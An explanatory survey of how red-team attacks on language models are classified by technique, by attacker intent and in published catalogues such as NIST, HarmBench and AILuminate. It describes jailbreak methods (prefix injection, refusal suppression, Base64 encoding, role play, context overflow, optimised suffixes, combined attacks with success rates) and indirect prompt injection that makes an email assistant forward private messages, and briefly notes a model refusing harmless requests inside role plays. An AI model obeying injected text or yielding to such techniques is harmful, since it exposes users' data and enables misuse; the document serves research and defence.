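# Taxonomies of attacks on language models: classifying red-team tests by technique, by intent and by published catalogue

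## What is being sorted when attacks on language models are classified?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Companies train models to follow instructions and refuse certain requests, then build applications on them, such as customer-service chatbots or assistants that read and send email. They also run red-team tests on these systems, or pay others to run them. A red-team test is a deliberate attempt to make a model or application misbehave, in order to find weaknesses before someone else does. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) describes a small red-teaming exercise in which 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome each spent two hours attacking a model. Some tried to draw out gender bias, and others tried to extract a word that the model had been instructed to keep secret. They produced 1,364 hostile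 conversations.

There are several reasonable ways to group those conversations. One can sort them by the technique the attacker used, by the behaviour the attacker wanted from the model, or by the categories in a catalogue that an organisation publishes and revises, such as OWASP's Top 10 or MITRE ATLAS. The same conversation will fall under a differently named category with each method.

### Jailbreaks, injections and two examples

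A jailbreak is an input meant to make a model produce output that its safety training or rules forbid. Prompt injection means placing instructions in a model's input that override those of the developer or user.

Injection is possible because a model reads everything as one stream of text. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, write the model's input as a triple, C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), u is the user's message, and d is the data the application fetches, such as documents, web pages and results from other software. The model should obey s and u and treat d only as material to work on. Nothing in the model enforces this, so any text in the input can in principle steer its behavior. Injection is direct if the attacker's text is in u, and indirect if it arrives in d, through a web page or an email that someone else wrote.

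Two harmless examples will help to keep the terms apart.

- Example A: a user asks a chatbot for a software licence key, and puts the request inside a role play about a relative.
- Example B: a web page carries hidden text that makes an email assistant forward a user's messages to an outsider.

The user is the attacker in A but the victim in B, where they may never learn that the page contained anything odd. Everyone would call B an indirect prompt injection, but people disagree about what to call A.

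### Where a jailbreak ends and an injection begins

Simon Willison, a software developer, coined the term prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which hostile input ends up inside a programmer's database command. In *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, Willison (2024) complained that people kept using one term when they meant the other. He counts an attack as prompt injection only if the application joins trusted text to untrusted text, whatever the attack looks like.

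In A, if the user sends the role play to a model with no system prompt, there are no developer's instructions to override, and the attack is a jailbreak. Damianakis and Psounis also classify the well-known "grandma" exploit, which A resembles, as a jailbreak. If a software company runs the chatbot with a system prompt that forbids handing out keys, the same words override a developer's instruction, so the attack is a direct injection. If the model's training also taught it to refuse requests for keys, the attack is a jailbreak as well. Damianakis and Psounis write that the two categories "overlap, but neither contains the other".

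Others draw the line by looking at the request. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), a direct injection is a request that would be fine in another setting but conflicts with a higher-priority instruction here. The paper's example is a request to reveal a pricing algorithm, which an internal auditor might be allowed to see. A jailbreak is a request the system should refuse in every setting, such as one for help with a biological weapon. By this test, A is an injection if the company would gladly give the key to a paying customer, and probably a jailbreak if the key is pirated. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) makes the same distinction and separates B from both because its instruction comes from a source with no authority to give one, whereas the user in A is legitimate but asks for the wrong thing.

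A third view is that injection and jailbreaking are stages of an attack. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) uses "injection" for getting the attacker's instructions into the model's input and "jailbreaking" for getting them past a limit that would otherwise block them, so one attack can include both. If the assistant in B had learned to refuse bulk forwarding, the hidden text would also need a passage to persuade it to comply, and that passage would be the jailbreak.

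The published schemes do not settle the distinction between jailbreaking and prompt injection either. OWASP's 2025 list files jailbreaking under prompt injection, as the vendor Pillar Security points out. NIST, the US standards agency, put it under direct injection in its own taxonomy, and Willison called this a misclassification in January 2024. A writer at Learn Prompting, a teaching site, describes giving up an earlier view of the two terms after a public argument on X. The boundary was still unsettled in August 2026, when Willison accepted a reader's point that a case he had covered was not a classic injection because the model never followed any instruction from the hostile website.

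The disagreement has practical consequences. Willison warns that a "prompt injection" detector trained on jailbreaks may stop an attack like A but let through one like B, whose text can read like an ordinary request to forward some mail. Much of the disagreement eases once the two terms are understood to describe different properties of an attack. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its goal and target, and an injection by how it works, so an attack can be both.

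### What a label can name

At least five different things about an attack could go on its label.

| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Role play about a relative | Instructions in text that a human reader cannot see |
| Intent | Get the model to output a licence key | Get the assistant to forward private messages |
| Entry point | The user's own message | A web page that the assistant reads |
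| Weakness in the application | Only the model's refusal protects the key | The assistant can send mail without asking the user |
| Resulting harm | Unpaid use of the software | Private correspondence in a stranger's hands |

Each row can change while the others stay the same. The user in A could pose as an administrator instead of using role play, and the intent would be the same. The page in B could contain an instruction to delete messages, and the technique and entry point would not change.

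Intent here means the behaviour that a test tries to elicit, not the state of mind of whoever typed the prompt. A paid tester and a software pirate may send identical messages. Harm is separate from intent, since the chatbot in A might invent a key that activates nothing, in which case the tester has elicited the behaviour but nobody has lost anything. Harm also depends heavily on the application. Willison notes that tricking a translation app into talking like a pirate does no real damage, while the same kind of attack on an assistant with access to email can.

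Researchers divide attacks in slightly different ways. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses two axes, each a question for sorting attacks. Its hazard categories describe the harmful outcome and its attack categories describe the mechanism, so a tester can try one mechanism against every hazard. Damianakis and Psounis separate four things: how the attacker constructs the text, how it reaches the model, what it asks for, and how the attacker found it (by hand, say, or with an automated search). They count the hiding in B as delivery because it changes what a human sees but not the model's input. Most people use "technique" to cover both construction and delivery.

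### Lists, hierarchies and axes

The simplest scheme is a list of labels, such as "jailbreak", "role play", "prompt injection" and "data leak". Example A fits the first two and perhaps all four, while Example B fits the last two. Because the labels describe different aspects of an attack, two careful people can file the same finding under different labels and both be right.

Overlapping categories were already a problem in computer security. Howard and Longstaff (1998), in *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, found overlapping entries in a list of 24 attack terms. The list included both viruses and logic bombs, for example, but a virus may contain a logic bomb. Attackers also combine methods, so most attacks would have several labels even if the terms were distinct.

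A hierarchy nests narrow categories inside broad ones, so a reader can stop at the broad category or go down to the detail. Giarrusso and colleagues use three levels. They put role play and fictional framing in a family of impersonation attacks and fictional scenarios, which is where A would go. But the hierarchy still sorts attacks only by persuasive trick, so B's web page has no natural place in it.

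A scheme with several axes gives each attack one label per question. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994) classified each of 50 documented flaws in ordinary software by how it entered the system, when it entered, and where in the system it appeared. Howard and Longstaff went further and split an incident into its parts, including the attacker, the tool, the vulnerability, the unauthorised result and the objective. Their vulnerability, result and objective correspond fairly closely to the weakness, harm and intent in the table above. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) combines a hierarchy for browsing with a two-axis grid for finding gaps.

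### What makes a taxonomy good

Howard and Longstaff, drawing on a 1994 book by Edward Amoroso, set out six properties that satisfactory categories should have:

1. They exclude one another, so that an item in one category belongs to no other.
2. Together they cover every possibility.
3. Their definitions are clear enough to leave no doubt about where an item goes.
4. Different people who classify the same item get the same result.
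5. They are logical and intuitive enough for people to adopt.
6. They give some insight into the field.

No scheme meets all six. Howard and Longstaff call a taxonomy an approximation of reality and expect it to fall short somewhere. Landwehr and colleagues aimed for exclusive and exhaustive categories but found them often infeasible at the finer levels. They also found intention "tricky" to characterise, since a feature a programmer adds on purpose for remote debugging can accidentally create a trapdoor. Howard and Longstaff criticised the Landwehr scheme because real attacks could fall into several of its categories.

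The first property is the hardest to keep when classifying attacks on language models. Damianakis and Psounis find that attacks usually combine several techniques, so they keep the categories distinct but let one attack carry several labels. This preserves the definitions, but the percentages no longer add up to 100.

Attack counts also depend on the unit being labelled. Damianakis and Psounis label individual attack instructions, taking each turn of a longer conversation separately. Giarrusso and colleagues label whole conversations, which average about three adversarial prompts each. A conversation with three role-play prompts could therefore count as three role plays in the first study and one in the second.

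Taxonomies can differ even when they sort by the same property. *Classifying Cyber Events* (2019) compares how earlier authors sorted the effects of cyberattacks. Howard used five categories, including theft of service and increased access, while Kjaerland, in 2005, used four: disrupt, distort, destruct and disclosure. Neither set is wrong because, as Landwehr and colleagues write, "A taxonomy is not simply a neutral structure for categorizing specimens." It carries a theory of what matters, so the categories should depend on the questions people want to answer.

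### What the sorting is for

One such question is where to spend effort. Landwehr and colleagues reasoned that if most flaws were accidental, more code review and testing would help, but if most were malicious, the money might be better spent on hiring trustworthy programmers. Howard (1998), in *Security Incidents on the Internet*, built a taxonomy to classify 4,299 incidents reported between 1989 and 1995, at a time when knowledge of such incidents was mostly anecdotal. He could then compare how often attackers used particular tools and vulnerabilities.

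Planning matters more for language models because nobody can try every attack. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that an attack text of 50 tokens (the word fragments that models read), drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, could take about 10^250 forms. Categories let a tester sample from each known kind of attack instead of writing many variations of one. They also expose gaps in existing tests. When Damianakis and Psounis labelled test sets by how the attacks are constructed, they found that widely used benchmarks for AI agents covered only part of the range. Shared names would also help, since Iyer and colleagues found one attack under 29 different names in the research literature.

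Comparing models also requires common categories. Maple and colleagues put the same 264 requests, 24 for each of eleven hazards, to eight openly available models, first plainly and then inside known jailbreaks. The average share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, but three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. Those three may be robust, or they may recognise the form of a jailbreak and refuse any request inside it. Scores sorted only by hazard would not show which explanation is right.

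Finally, people outside the test team have to read the results. Maple and colleagues list deployment decisions, risk management and emerging governance requirements among the uses of jailbreak benchmarks. These readers want different labels. A manager deciding whether to launch the email assistant in example B, or a regulator asking about it afterwards, needs to know that private messages could leak, while the engineer repairing it needs to know that it sends mail without asking permission.

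## How are attacks grouped by technique?

A technique label records how an attack worked, which an engineer needs to know to repair a model after a red-team test. Some researchers derived their lists of techniques from a theory of why safety training fails, while others worked from interviews with people who attack models or from competition entries, or merged earlier lists. The choice of source affects the categories, so the same attack can end up under headings that look unrelated.

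### Starting from why safety training fails

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why a model's refusals can fail, starting from how companies train models. A model first learns to continue text from a huge and varied collection (pretraining). It then learns to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests.

One group of attacks exploits competing objectives. Training pushes a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets these goals against each other. In prefix injection, the attacker tells the model to begin its answer with a phrase of cheerful agreement. The model follows the instruction because it looks harmless, and refusals rarely come after such phrases in pretraining text. Refusal suppression has a similar effect by forbidding the words that refusals usually contain.

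The other is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model understands some inputs that it never learned to refuse. The standard example is Base64, a way of writing any data as a string of ordinary characters. GPT-4 could read requests in Base64, but its safety training probably contained few of them.

Wei and colleagues tested these ideas with 32 harmful requests drawn from the red-teaming work of OpenAI and Anthropic. Prefix injection made GPT-4 answer 22% of them, but only 6% when the required opening was just "Hello!". Refusal suppression worked on 25%, but on none when the researchers reversed its rules to encourage apologies. This is decent evidence that the attacks succeeded through the proposed mechanism and not merely because of their odd wording, although the researchers could not inspect either company's training and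 call their confirmation indirect.

Grouping attacks by cause helps point to a remedy. Wei and colleagues argue that a larger model will not remove competing objectives, because the conflict comes from what the training rewards. Mismatched generalisation can get worse with size. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand the Base64 requests (91% of its answers were unclear), while the more capable GPT-4 understood them and gave harmful answers to about a third. Both models are long out of date, but the reasoning doesn't depend on them.

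Two causes are too few for planning tests, however. Ciphers, rare languages and unusual output formats all count as mismatched generalisation, but a tester would want to try each separately. Later researchers have kept both causes and added detail. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) refines them according to which domains of language the training covered.

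### Starting from what attackers do

Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) based the groups in *Summon a Demon and Bind it* on interviews with 28 people who attack language models, held in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. They began with those who posted most about attacking models and asked each one for further names. The group included professors, a penetration tester, an artist and an inventory worker at a cannabis farm. They asked for live demonstrations on a shared screen, then tagged the transcripts and sorted the tags until the groups fitted the material.

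They ended up with 12 strategies and 35 techniques in five categories:

- language, such as writing a request in code
- rhetoric, which covers ordinary persuasion
- possible worlds, where the attacker imagines a setting with different rules
- fictionalizing, which borrows genres and roles
- stratagems, which exploit knowledge of how the system runs

Most of the technique names come from the participants, while Inie and colleagues named the strategies and categories. The researchers found that techniques often go out of date sooner than strategies. A tester maintaining a collection of attacks could therefore keep the strategies as fairly stable headings and replace the techniques under them.

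Interviews also reveal techniques that nobody could find by reading prompts, such as regenerating the response or raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. One participant described people who regenerate an answer 100 times, get 12 toxic ones and call the model 12% toxic.

The list covers one online community during one winter. Inie and colleagues expected many of its entries to be obsolete by the time anyone read them. It has no heading for instructions that arrive through a web page, as they do in example B, the email assistant.

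*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) lists 29 attack techniques. The researchers gathered techniques from earlier papers, merged duplicates and added new ones from the entries to a competition they organised. More than 2,800 people entered, writing over 600,000 prompts. They tried to make three models print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key instead of doing an assigned task such as translation.

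Schulhoff and colleagues arranged the 29 techniques as an ontology, a map of how the techniques relate. A "kind of" link joins typos to obfuscation, since typos are one way to obscure a word. A "part of" link joins a simple instruction to the special-case attack, in which the attacker announces an exception to the rules and then gives an instruction. The scheme therefore has a place for attacks made of several pieces, which it needed because almost every prompt in the collection contained two or more instructions. Schulhoff and colleagues are less clear about the second most common technique, which they identify as instructions to ignore earlier text in one place and as context continuation in another.

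The competition's rules shaped the techniques. One team found that ChatGPT printed the required phrase but then kept writing, which counted as a failure. The team therefore padded its prompt with thousands of characters until the model had room for only a few more words. Schulhoff and colleagues named this context overflow, and it spread because a success against ChatGPT earned double points. Hardly anyone outside a contest would need it for that purpose. Damianakis and Psounis observe that the ontology has no class for social engineering, perhaps because getting a model to print a harmless phrase takes little persuasion.

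### Merging the lists and trying them out

By 2025 there were enough lists of attack techniques that they needed reconciling. Giarrusso and colleagues combined techniques from Wei and colleagues, the HackAPrompt competition, a catalogue of 40 persuasion techniques and several other schemes. They matched up different names for the same technique and grouped the techniques into seven families by the main way each gets past a model's safeguards. They then refined the scheme using what they saw in the exercise at Sapienza University.

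The students attacked Minerva-7B, a fairly small model built for Italian and English, and wrote mostly in Italian. They worked in groups on nine tasks. Besides gender bias and the secret word, the targets included ethnic bias, private data, harmful information, false statements, an arbitrary rule to break and the text of the system prompt. The researchers labelled each conversation by hand with every technique it contained. The attacks succeeded in 185 of the 1,364 conversations (13.6%).

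| Family | What the attacker does | Conversations | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | Gives the model a role or a story | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Goal conflict | Sets other instructions against the safety rules | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Cognitive overload | Buries the request in complex or distracting material | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | Uses argument, emotion, urgency or threats | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
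| Data poisoning | Plants false facts or unsafe examples, or escalates slowly | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Disguises the wording | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
| Privilege escalation | Claims administrator rights or a special mode | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
| Automatic attacks (outside the seven) | Pastes in a trigger that a program found earlier | 51 | 12 | 23.5% |
| No technique | Asks directly | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

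"Data poisoning" usually means tampering with the data that a model learns from. Here it refers only to the conversation.

Role play was the most common technique in combined attacks, with 331 uses, 240 of which asked the model to play another AI. Prefix injection had an unusually high success rate of 31.1%, with 19 successes.

The table is not a reliable ranking of techniques, because the students chose their own methods and the tasks differed in difficulty. Breaking an arbitrary rule had a 48% success rate, so any technique that students favoured for that task looks better than it is. Some of the counts are also small, so with three fewer successes, automatic attacks would be about level with data poisoning.

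The low figure for encoding may not show that the model is safe either. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, compared six models they reached through an online service with five smaller ones they ran themselves. In 20.3% of cases, the smaller models answered a plain harmful request but gave no harmful answer after an attack had rewritten it. For the online models, the figure was 4.2%. Some of the rewritten requests were too hard for the smaller models to understand, as Base64 had been for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Minerva-7B is also small, so it may have resisted some disguised requests only because it didn't understand them.

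### When one attack uses several techniques

The nine rows of the table contain 2,457 conversations in all, though the students held only 1,364, because most conversations carried more than one label. Some researchers prefer to avoid this. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, sorted more than 30 published attack methods into seven types, with one type for each method:

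- Logprob-based attacks use signals from inside the model, such as the probabilities it gives to each next word, to search for a working prompt.
- Shuffle-based attacks make small changes to the surface of the text, such as reordering it.
- LLM-based attacks use another language model to write and improve the prompts.
- Multi-round attacks steer the model over several turns of conversation.
- Flaw-based attacks exploit a weakness of particular models, such as poor handling of some languages.
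- Strategy-based attacks rely on persuasion or framing that people devised.
- Template-based attacks start from complete prompts and generate variations on them.

These types are based on different criteria. "Logprob-based" refers to what the attacker can see, "LLM-based" to the attacker's tools, "multi-round" to the form of the dialogue and "flaw-based" to the model under attack. An attack in which a language model conducts a persuasive conversation over five turns therefore fits three of the seven types. Xu and colleagues assign such cases by their "dominant mechanism".

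Classifying each method by its main mechanism means that every method counts once, percentages add up to 100, and it is easy to choose representative attacks for a benchmark, as Xu and colleagues later did with 13 attacks. But people may disagree about which mechanism is the main one. Xu and colleagues conclude that logprob-based, strategy-based and LLM-based attacks dominate the field, but that conclusion depends partly on where they put the mixed cases. They also record the attacker's access and use of feedback separately for each method.

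Hong and colleagues instead give a method every label that applies, because a single dominant label would hide combinations. Damianakis and Psounis go further and label pieces of the attack text. They ask which parts of the text an attacker could change while still making the same request, and find six: the instruction itself, its apparent source, its legibility, the reason to comply, the situation and the form of the response. Each part defines a class. For example, forged formatting that imitates a system message is structural spoofing, while a claim in ordinary prose to be the boss is social engineering. An attack can contain both, but each piece belongs to only one class. The exception is obfuscation, which rewrites the words of another piece and so shares its text.

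Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,663 attack templates from public benchmarks and found that only 38.3% belonged to just one class. Much of this overlap comes from instruction manipulation, a class that applies to 99.2% of the templates because nearly every injection contains a command. Since 77% of the templates use at most two classes, a single label for the more informative class would describe most of them fairly well. It would leave out much more about the other 23%, which use three or more classes.

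The schemes also differ over where to put fairly ordinary attacks:

| | Role play with an unrestricted persona | Request written in a cipher | Slow escalation over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Competing objectives | Mismatched generalisation | Not covered |
| Inie and colleagues | Fictionalizing | Language | Rhetoric |
| Giarrusso and colleagues | Impersonation and fictional scenarios | Encoding and obfuscation | Data poisoning |
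| Xu and colleagues | Strategy-based | Flaw-based | Multi-round |
| Damianakis and Psounis | Scenario framing | Obfuscation | Social engineering |

Nearly all the taxonomies have a category for ciphers, though they give it different names. Escalation is harder to classify because it can count as a form of persuasion, a way of corrupting the conversation, or simply a long dialogue.

When a conversation has several labels, its success is hard to attribute to any one technique. The table counts the 185 successes at Sapienza as 330 because it credits each success in full to every label on the conversation. A technique family's success rate is therefore the rate for all conversations that include it, whatever else the student tried in them.

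Combining techniques can make an attack much more successful. Wei and colleagues joined prefix injection, refusal suppression and Base64 in one attack on Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Alone, the three techniques worked on 0%, 16% and 38% of requests. Together they worked on 66%, more than the sum of the three. It is unclear from these figures whether prefix injection, useless by itself, contributed anything. In the Sapienza tests, however, the best pair of techniques, prefix injection with objective juxtaposition (mixing a legitimate aim with a harmful one), succeeded in 6 of 20 conversations (30%), no better than the 31.1% for prefix injection overall.

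The only safe way to learn what a technique adds is to run the same attack with and without it, as Wei and colleagues did with "Hello!". Hong and colleagues warn that labels alone do not establish causes. In their results for the five smaller models, attacks that used another language model to search for prompts seemed to have an advantage over other categories, but the advantage reversed when the researchers left out a single method, GPTFuzzer.

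### When the search is confused with the prompt

Attacks found by programs such as GPTFuzzer and GCG are also hard to group by technique. GCG uses a model's internal calculations to build strings of apparent nonsense that make the model comply, and anyone can then paste such a string into a chat. The attack could be classified as "automated optimisation", after the way the string was found, or as "a meaningless suffix", after the string itself.

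The students at Sapienza had no time to run their own searches, but they could paste in triggers that other researchers had published. Giarrusso and colleagues put conversations that relied mainly on such triggers under "automatic attacks", which they treat separately from the seven families. However, their encoding family also has an entry for short trigger phrases, including ones that a program discovered, so the same string could go in either place. The 23.5% success rate for automatic attacks does not measure the success of automated search, since it comes from a few strings that researchers had already selected because they worked.

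Classifying attacks by search method is also ambiguous. GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN are both programs that search for attack prompts. Xu and colleagues classify GPTFuzzer as template-based and AutoDAN as logprob-based. Giarrusso and colleagues classify both as genetic algorithms, because both programs keep a population of prompts, alter them and retain the most successful.

The distinction matters for a defence that reads incoming text. A filter that looks for gibberish may stop a string from GCG but will miss a fluent story written by an attacking language model, though both attacks are automated. Damianakis and Psounis therefore leave the search method out of their scheme and classify the resulting text, usually as obfuscation in GCG's case. The search method is still worth recording in a separate field because it shows what access and how many attempts an attacker needs, which matters to a company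 deciding whether to reveal word probabilities or limit requests per user.

### What a technique label is good for, and what it omits

Technique labels are most useful for choosing defences. Damianakis and Psounis pair each of their classes with a kind of countermeasure. A developer can counter structural spoofing by marking off trusted text more strictly, obfuscation by having a filter decode the input before checking it, and false claims of authority by having the application verify the person's identity outside the prompt.

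Technique labels also show when a defence has been tested against the wrong attacks. In a competition where people attacked an email assistant with working defences, 69% of a sample of attack templates used obfuscation. The share was 5% in the benchmark templates, so a developer who relied on the benchmarks would have had little warning of such attacks.

Training a model to resist one technique can leave it vulnerable to others. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack they tried on it failed. The model even refused a harmless request inside the same role plays. Yet for each of their 32 harmful requests, at least one of their other attacks worked. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, a 2026 paper, hypothesizes that techniques a model resists individually can still succeed in combination.

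Labels for technique can also help detect an attack before it succeeds. In a slow escalation, each message may look innocent, and the harmful content appears only near the end. A detector that looks for harmful topics has little evidence until then, but one that looks for attempts to steer the conversation could react earlier. Giarrusso and colleagues give this as their main reason for labelling techniques. In a small trial, GPT-5 recognised more of the successful attacks when its instructions included their taxonomy.

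How strictly one defines technique determines what the label leaves out. Damianakis and Psounis treat hiding text as delivery, so their scheme might label the hidden text in example B only as a plain command. An identical command typed openly by a user would get the same label. They examined 13 publicly disclosed incidents from 2024 to 2026 and found that delivery was the trick that mattered in many of them.

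The label also doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. One popular role-play prompt, AIM, got harmful answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo on 97% of the requests, from GPT-4 on 75% and from Claude v1.3 on none. The label doesn't show the attacker's aim, either. The Sapienza students often presented a request as research or some other respectable activity, a technique that Giarrusso and colleagues call benign context framing. This technique appeared in at least one successful attack on each of the nine tasks, from drawing out gender bias to uncovering the hidden word.

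## How are attacks grouped by what the attacker wants?

A label for the attacker's aim can name either a property of the system that the attack broke, which engineers call a security objective, or a behaviour that the model should not show. In example B, where the email assistant forwards private messages, a security engineer might record that the attack breached the privacy of the user's mail, which is a security objective. In example A, where the chatbot gives away a licence key, a content-policy team might record the forbidden behaviour "helps with software piracy". People use the word "intent" for both, although piracy fits poorly in a list of security objectives and the forwarded mail may have no good place in a list of forbidden behaviours.

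### Security objectives in the NIST taxonomy

NIST publishes a detailed scheme for sorting attacks by objective. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) separates attacks on predictive AI, such as software that recognises road signs, from attacks on generative AI, which includes language models. It sorts attacks on generative AI by the attacker's goal, what the attacker controls, whether the attack happens during training or after deployment, and how much the attacker knows about the system's workings. This edition dates from March 2025, and NIST listed no newer one as of November 2026.

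The generative branch has four objectives:

- In an availability breakdown, the attacker stops other people from getting timely and consistent use of the system.
- In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the system fail at its intended task and produce what the attacker wants instead.
- In a privacy compromise, the attacker gains access to restricted information, such as training data, the model's internal parameters or documents that the application can read.
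- In misuse enablement, the attacker gets around restrictions that the owner has placed on what the system may produce.

Attacks on availability, integrity or privacy mainly harm the system's owner and users. Misuse enablement can harm people who have never used the system, such as recipients of scam messages that a chatbot wrote.

Vassilev and colleagues also list four attacker capabilities. An attacker with query access can send messages to the model. One with resource control can alter documents or web pages that the model reads during use. One with control of the training data can plant examples in it, and one with control of the model can change its parameters, for instance by training away its refusals. Recording the capability helps a defender decide what to protect. For example, limiting the number of queries per user would not prevent the attack in example B, because the attacker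 never sends the assistant a message.

The same technique can serve different objectives. Vassilev and colleagues describe hidden instructions that forbid a chatbot to use its search tool (availability), make it recommend fraudulent products (integrity), or make the model in an email program forward messages to the attacker (privacy). Their index therefore lists indirect prompt injection under all three headings with the same identifier, NISTAML.015. Someone who sees only this identifier in a red-team report learns how the attack was delivered but not what the attacker wanted.

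Besides the four objectives, the index has a fifth top-level heading for supply chain attacks, which covers tampering with a model before the victim adopts it. This heading describes a means of access, which an attacker could use to pursue any of several objectives. Some attacks also have two objectives. Vassilev and colleagues describe injected instructions that make a chatbot coax information out of its user and then leak it, which they call a blend of integrity and privacy attacks.

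### Why misuse needs a list of its own

Vassilev and colleagues deliberately do not divide misuse into types. They reason that attackers use much the same techniques to get around a model's restrictions whatever misuse they intend, so a taxonomy can describe those techniques without saying what the restrictions forbid. In their taxonomy, a request for a weapon recipe and a request for a defamatory article therefore have the same objective.

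This is good enough for an engineer who wants to make refusals harder to bypass, but it doesn't help a company decide whether to release a model, because the company needs to know which forbidden things the model will do. Hazard lists fill that gap by dividing misuse into kinds of content or behaviour. Three of them show how differently people make these lists.

### How hazard lists are made

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) wrote a common set of harmful requests for *HarmBench* because researchers were testing automated attacks in at least nine incompatible ways. They had GPT-4 combine the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI into a summary, which they used as a guide to write 510 behaviours by hand. They chose behaviours that most reasonable people would not want a public model to show. They sorted these into seven "semantic" categories, such as cybercrime and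 harassment, with one called "general harm" for behaviours that did not fit the others.

HarmBench also has four "functional" categories: standard, copyright, contextual (the request comes with background text) and multimodal (it comes with an image). Apart from copyright, which appears in both sets, these describe the form of the test item, not its intent. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) still describes HarmBench by these two axes, but the policies HarmBench is based on are now nearly three years old.

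*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) kept much closer to official documents. Its researchers read every line of eight government policies from the EU, the US and China and 16 company policies from nine developers, gave each risk a category, and merged categories that differed only in wording. They did this without language models, to avoid invented entries. They then grouped the categories into broader ones, with four at the top: system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights risks. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) is a benchmark organised by the same hierarchy.

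AIR 2024 has 314 narrow categories, but the list is less varied than it looks because 132 of them cover just two subjects, privacy and discrimination. It combines each kind of privacy violation with each type of sensitive data to get 72 categories, and combines discriminatory activities with 20 protected characteristics, such as race and age, to get another 60.

Building a list from policies also shows how much the policies differ. The researchers found 11 kinds of harassment across all the documents, but no company's policy named more than six. Only the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Baidu prohibited "disrupting social order", which includes subverting state authority, and the researchers regard some such rules as censorship. No company prohibited the disempowerment of workers, a category taken from the US executive order of October 2023 (since revoked). A list made this way includes whatever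 governments and companies chose to forbid, so a longer list isn't necessarily better.

MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that develops AI benchmarks, decided by committee. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe a working group, open to anyone, that chose its hazards by consensus. It wanted a minimum standard that companies in any country could adopt, so it kept the list to 12:

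- The physical hazards are violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
- The nonphysical hazards are intellectual property, defamation, nonviolent crimes, hate and privacy.
- The contextual hazards are sexual content and specialised advice (financial, medical, legal or electoral).

Each hazard has a definition of acceptable and unacceptable responses. A response may describe a violent crime, for example, but may not enable, encourage or endorse one. False and damaging claims about a real person count as defamation only if that person is alive. Medical advice is acceptable with a disclaimer, and annotators do not check whether the advice is correct.

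In June 2026 MLCommons was still using 12 hazard categories across its AILuminate benchmarks. It leaves out bias because, it says, bias takes repeated interactions to appear and the benchmark tests one message and one response at a time.

| List | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (2024) | 510 behaviours in 7 semantic categories | Four companies' usage policies and the researchers' judgement |
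| AIR 2024 | 314 categories, grouped into 45, 16 and finally 4 | 8 government policies and 16 company policies |
| AILuminate (current) | 12 hazards in 3 groups | Consensus of an open working group |

### The same behaviour in different places

If a model gives out a private person's home address, the response clearly falls under AILuminate's privacy hazard, whose definition mentions home addresses. AIR 2024 puts doxxing (exposing someone's private details) under harassment, along with bullying and trolling, but it also has privacy categories for location data. Two careful people using AIR 2024 alone might therefore file the address differently, depending on whether they classify it by the type of information or by what its release does to the person.

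A model that gives out people's addresses could therefore lose marks for privacy on one benchmark and for harassment on another, so comparing its two privacy scores would be misleading. The classifications differ even more on unqualified medical advice. AILuminate treats it as hazardous content, while AIR 2024 groups it with operational misuses such as the unsafe operation of autonomous systems.

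The two meanings of intent are easiest to confuse in AIR 2024's security categories. These are named confidentiality, integrity and availability, after the traditional goals of computer security, and NIST uses nearly the same words. In AIR 2024 the categories mostly cover attacks on other people's computers that a user might carry out with the model's help, while in the NIST taxonomy they cover attacks on the AI system itself. A request for a program that steals passwords from a bank would probably be a confidentiality risk in AIR 2024 but misuse enablement in the NIST taxonomy, because the program doesn't target the AI system's own secrets.

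### Both meanings applied to examples A and B

| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Objective (NIST) | Misuse enablement or privacy compromise | Privacy compromise |
| Capability (NIST) | Query access | Resource control |
| Stage (NIST) | Deployment | Deployment |
| AILuminate hazard | Probably intellectual property | Privacy, if the forwarded mail contains sensitive details |
| AIR 2024 category | Probably intellectual property rights | Unauthorised privacy violations |

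The objective of A depends on where the key comes from. If the company keeps valid keys in a database that the chatbot can read, the attacker wants restricted information from the system, so the attack is a privacy compromise. If the model produces a key from its general knowledge and its training is the only safeguard against doing so, misuse enablement fits better. The company can repair the first case by removing the chatbot's access to the database, but that repair isn't available in the second.

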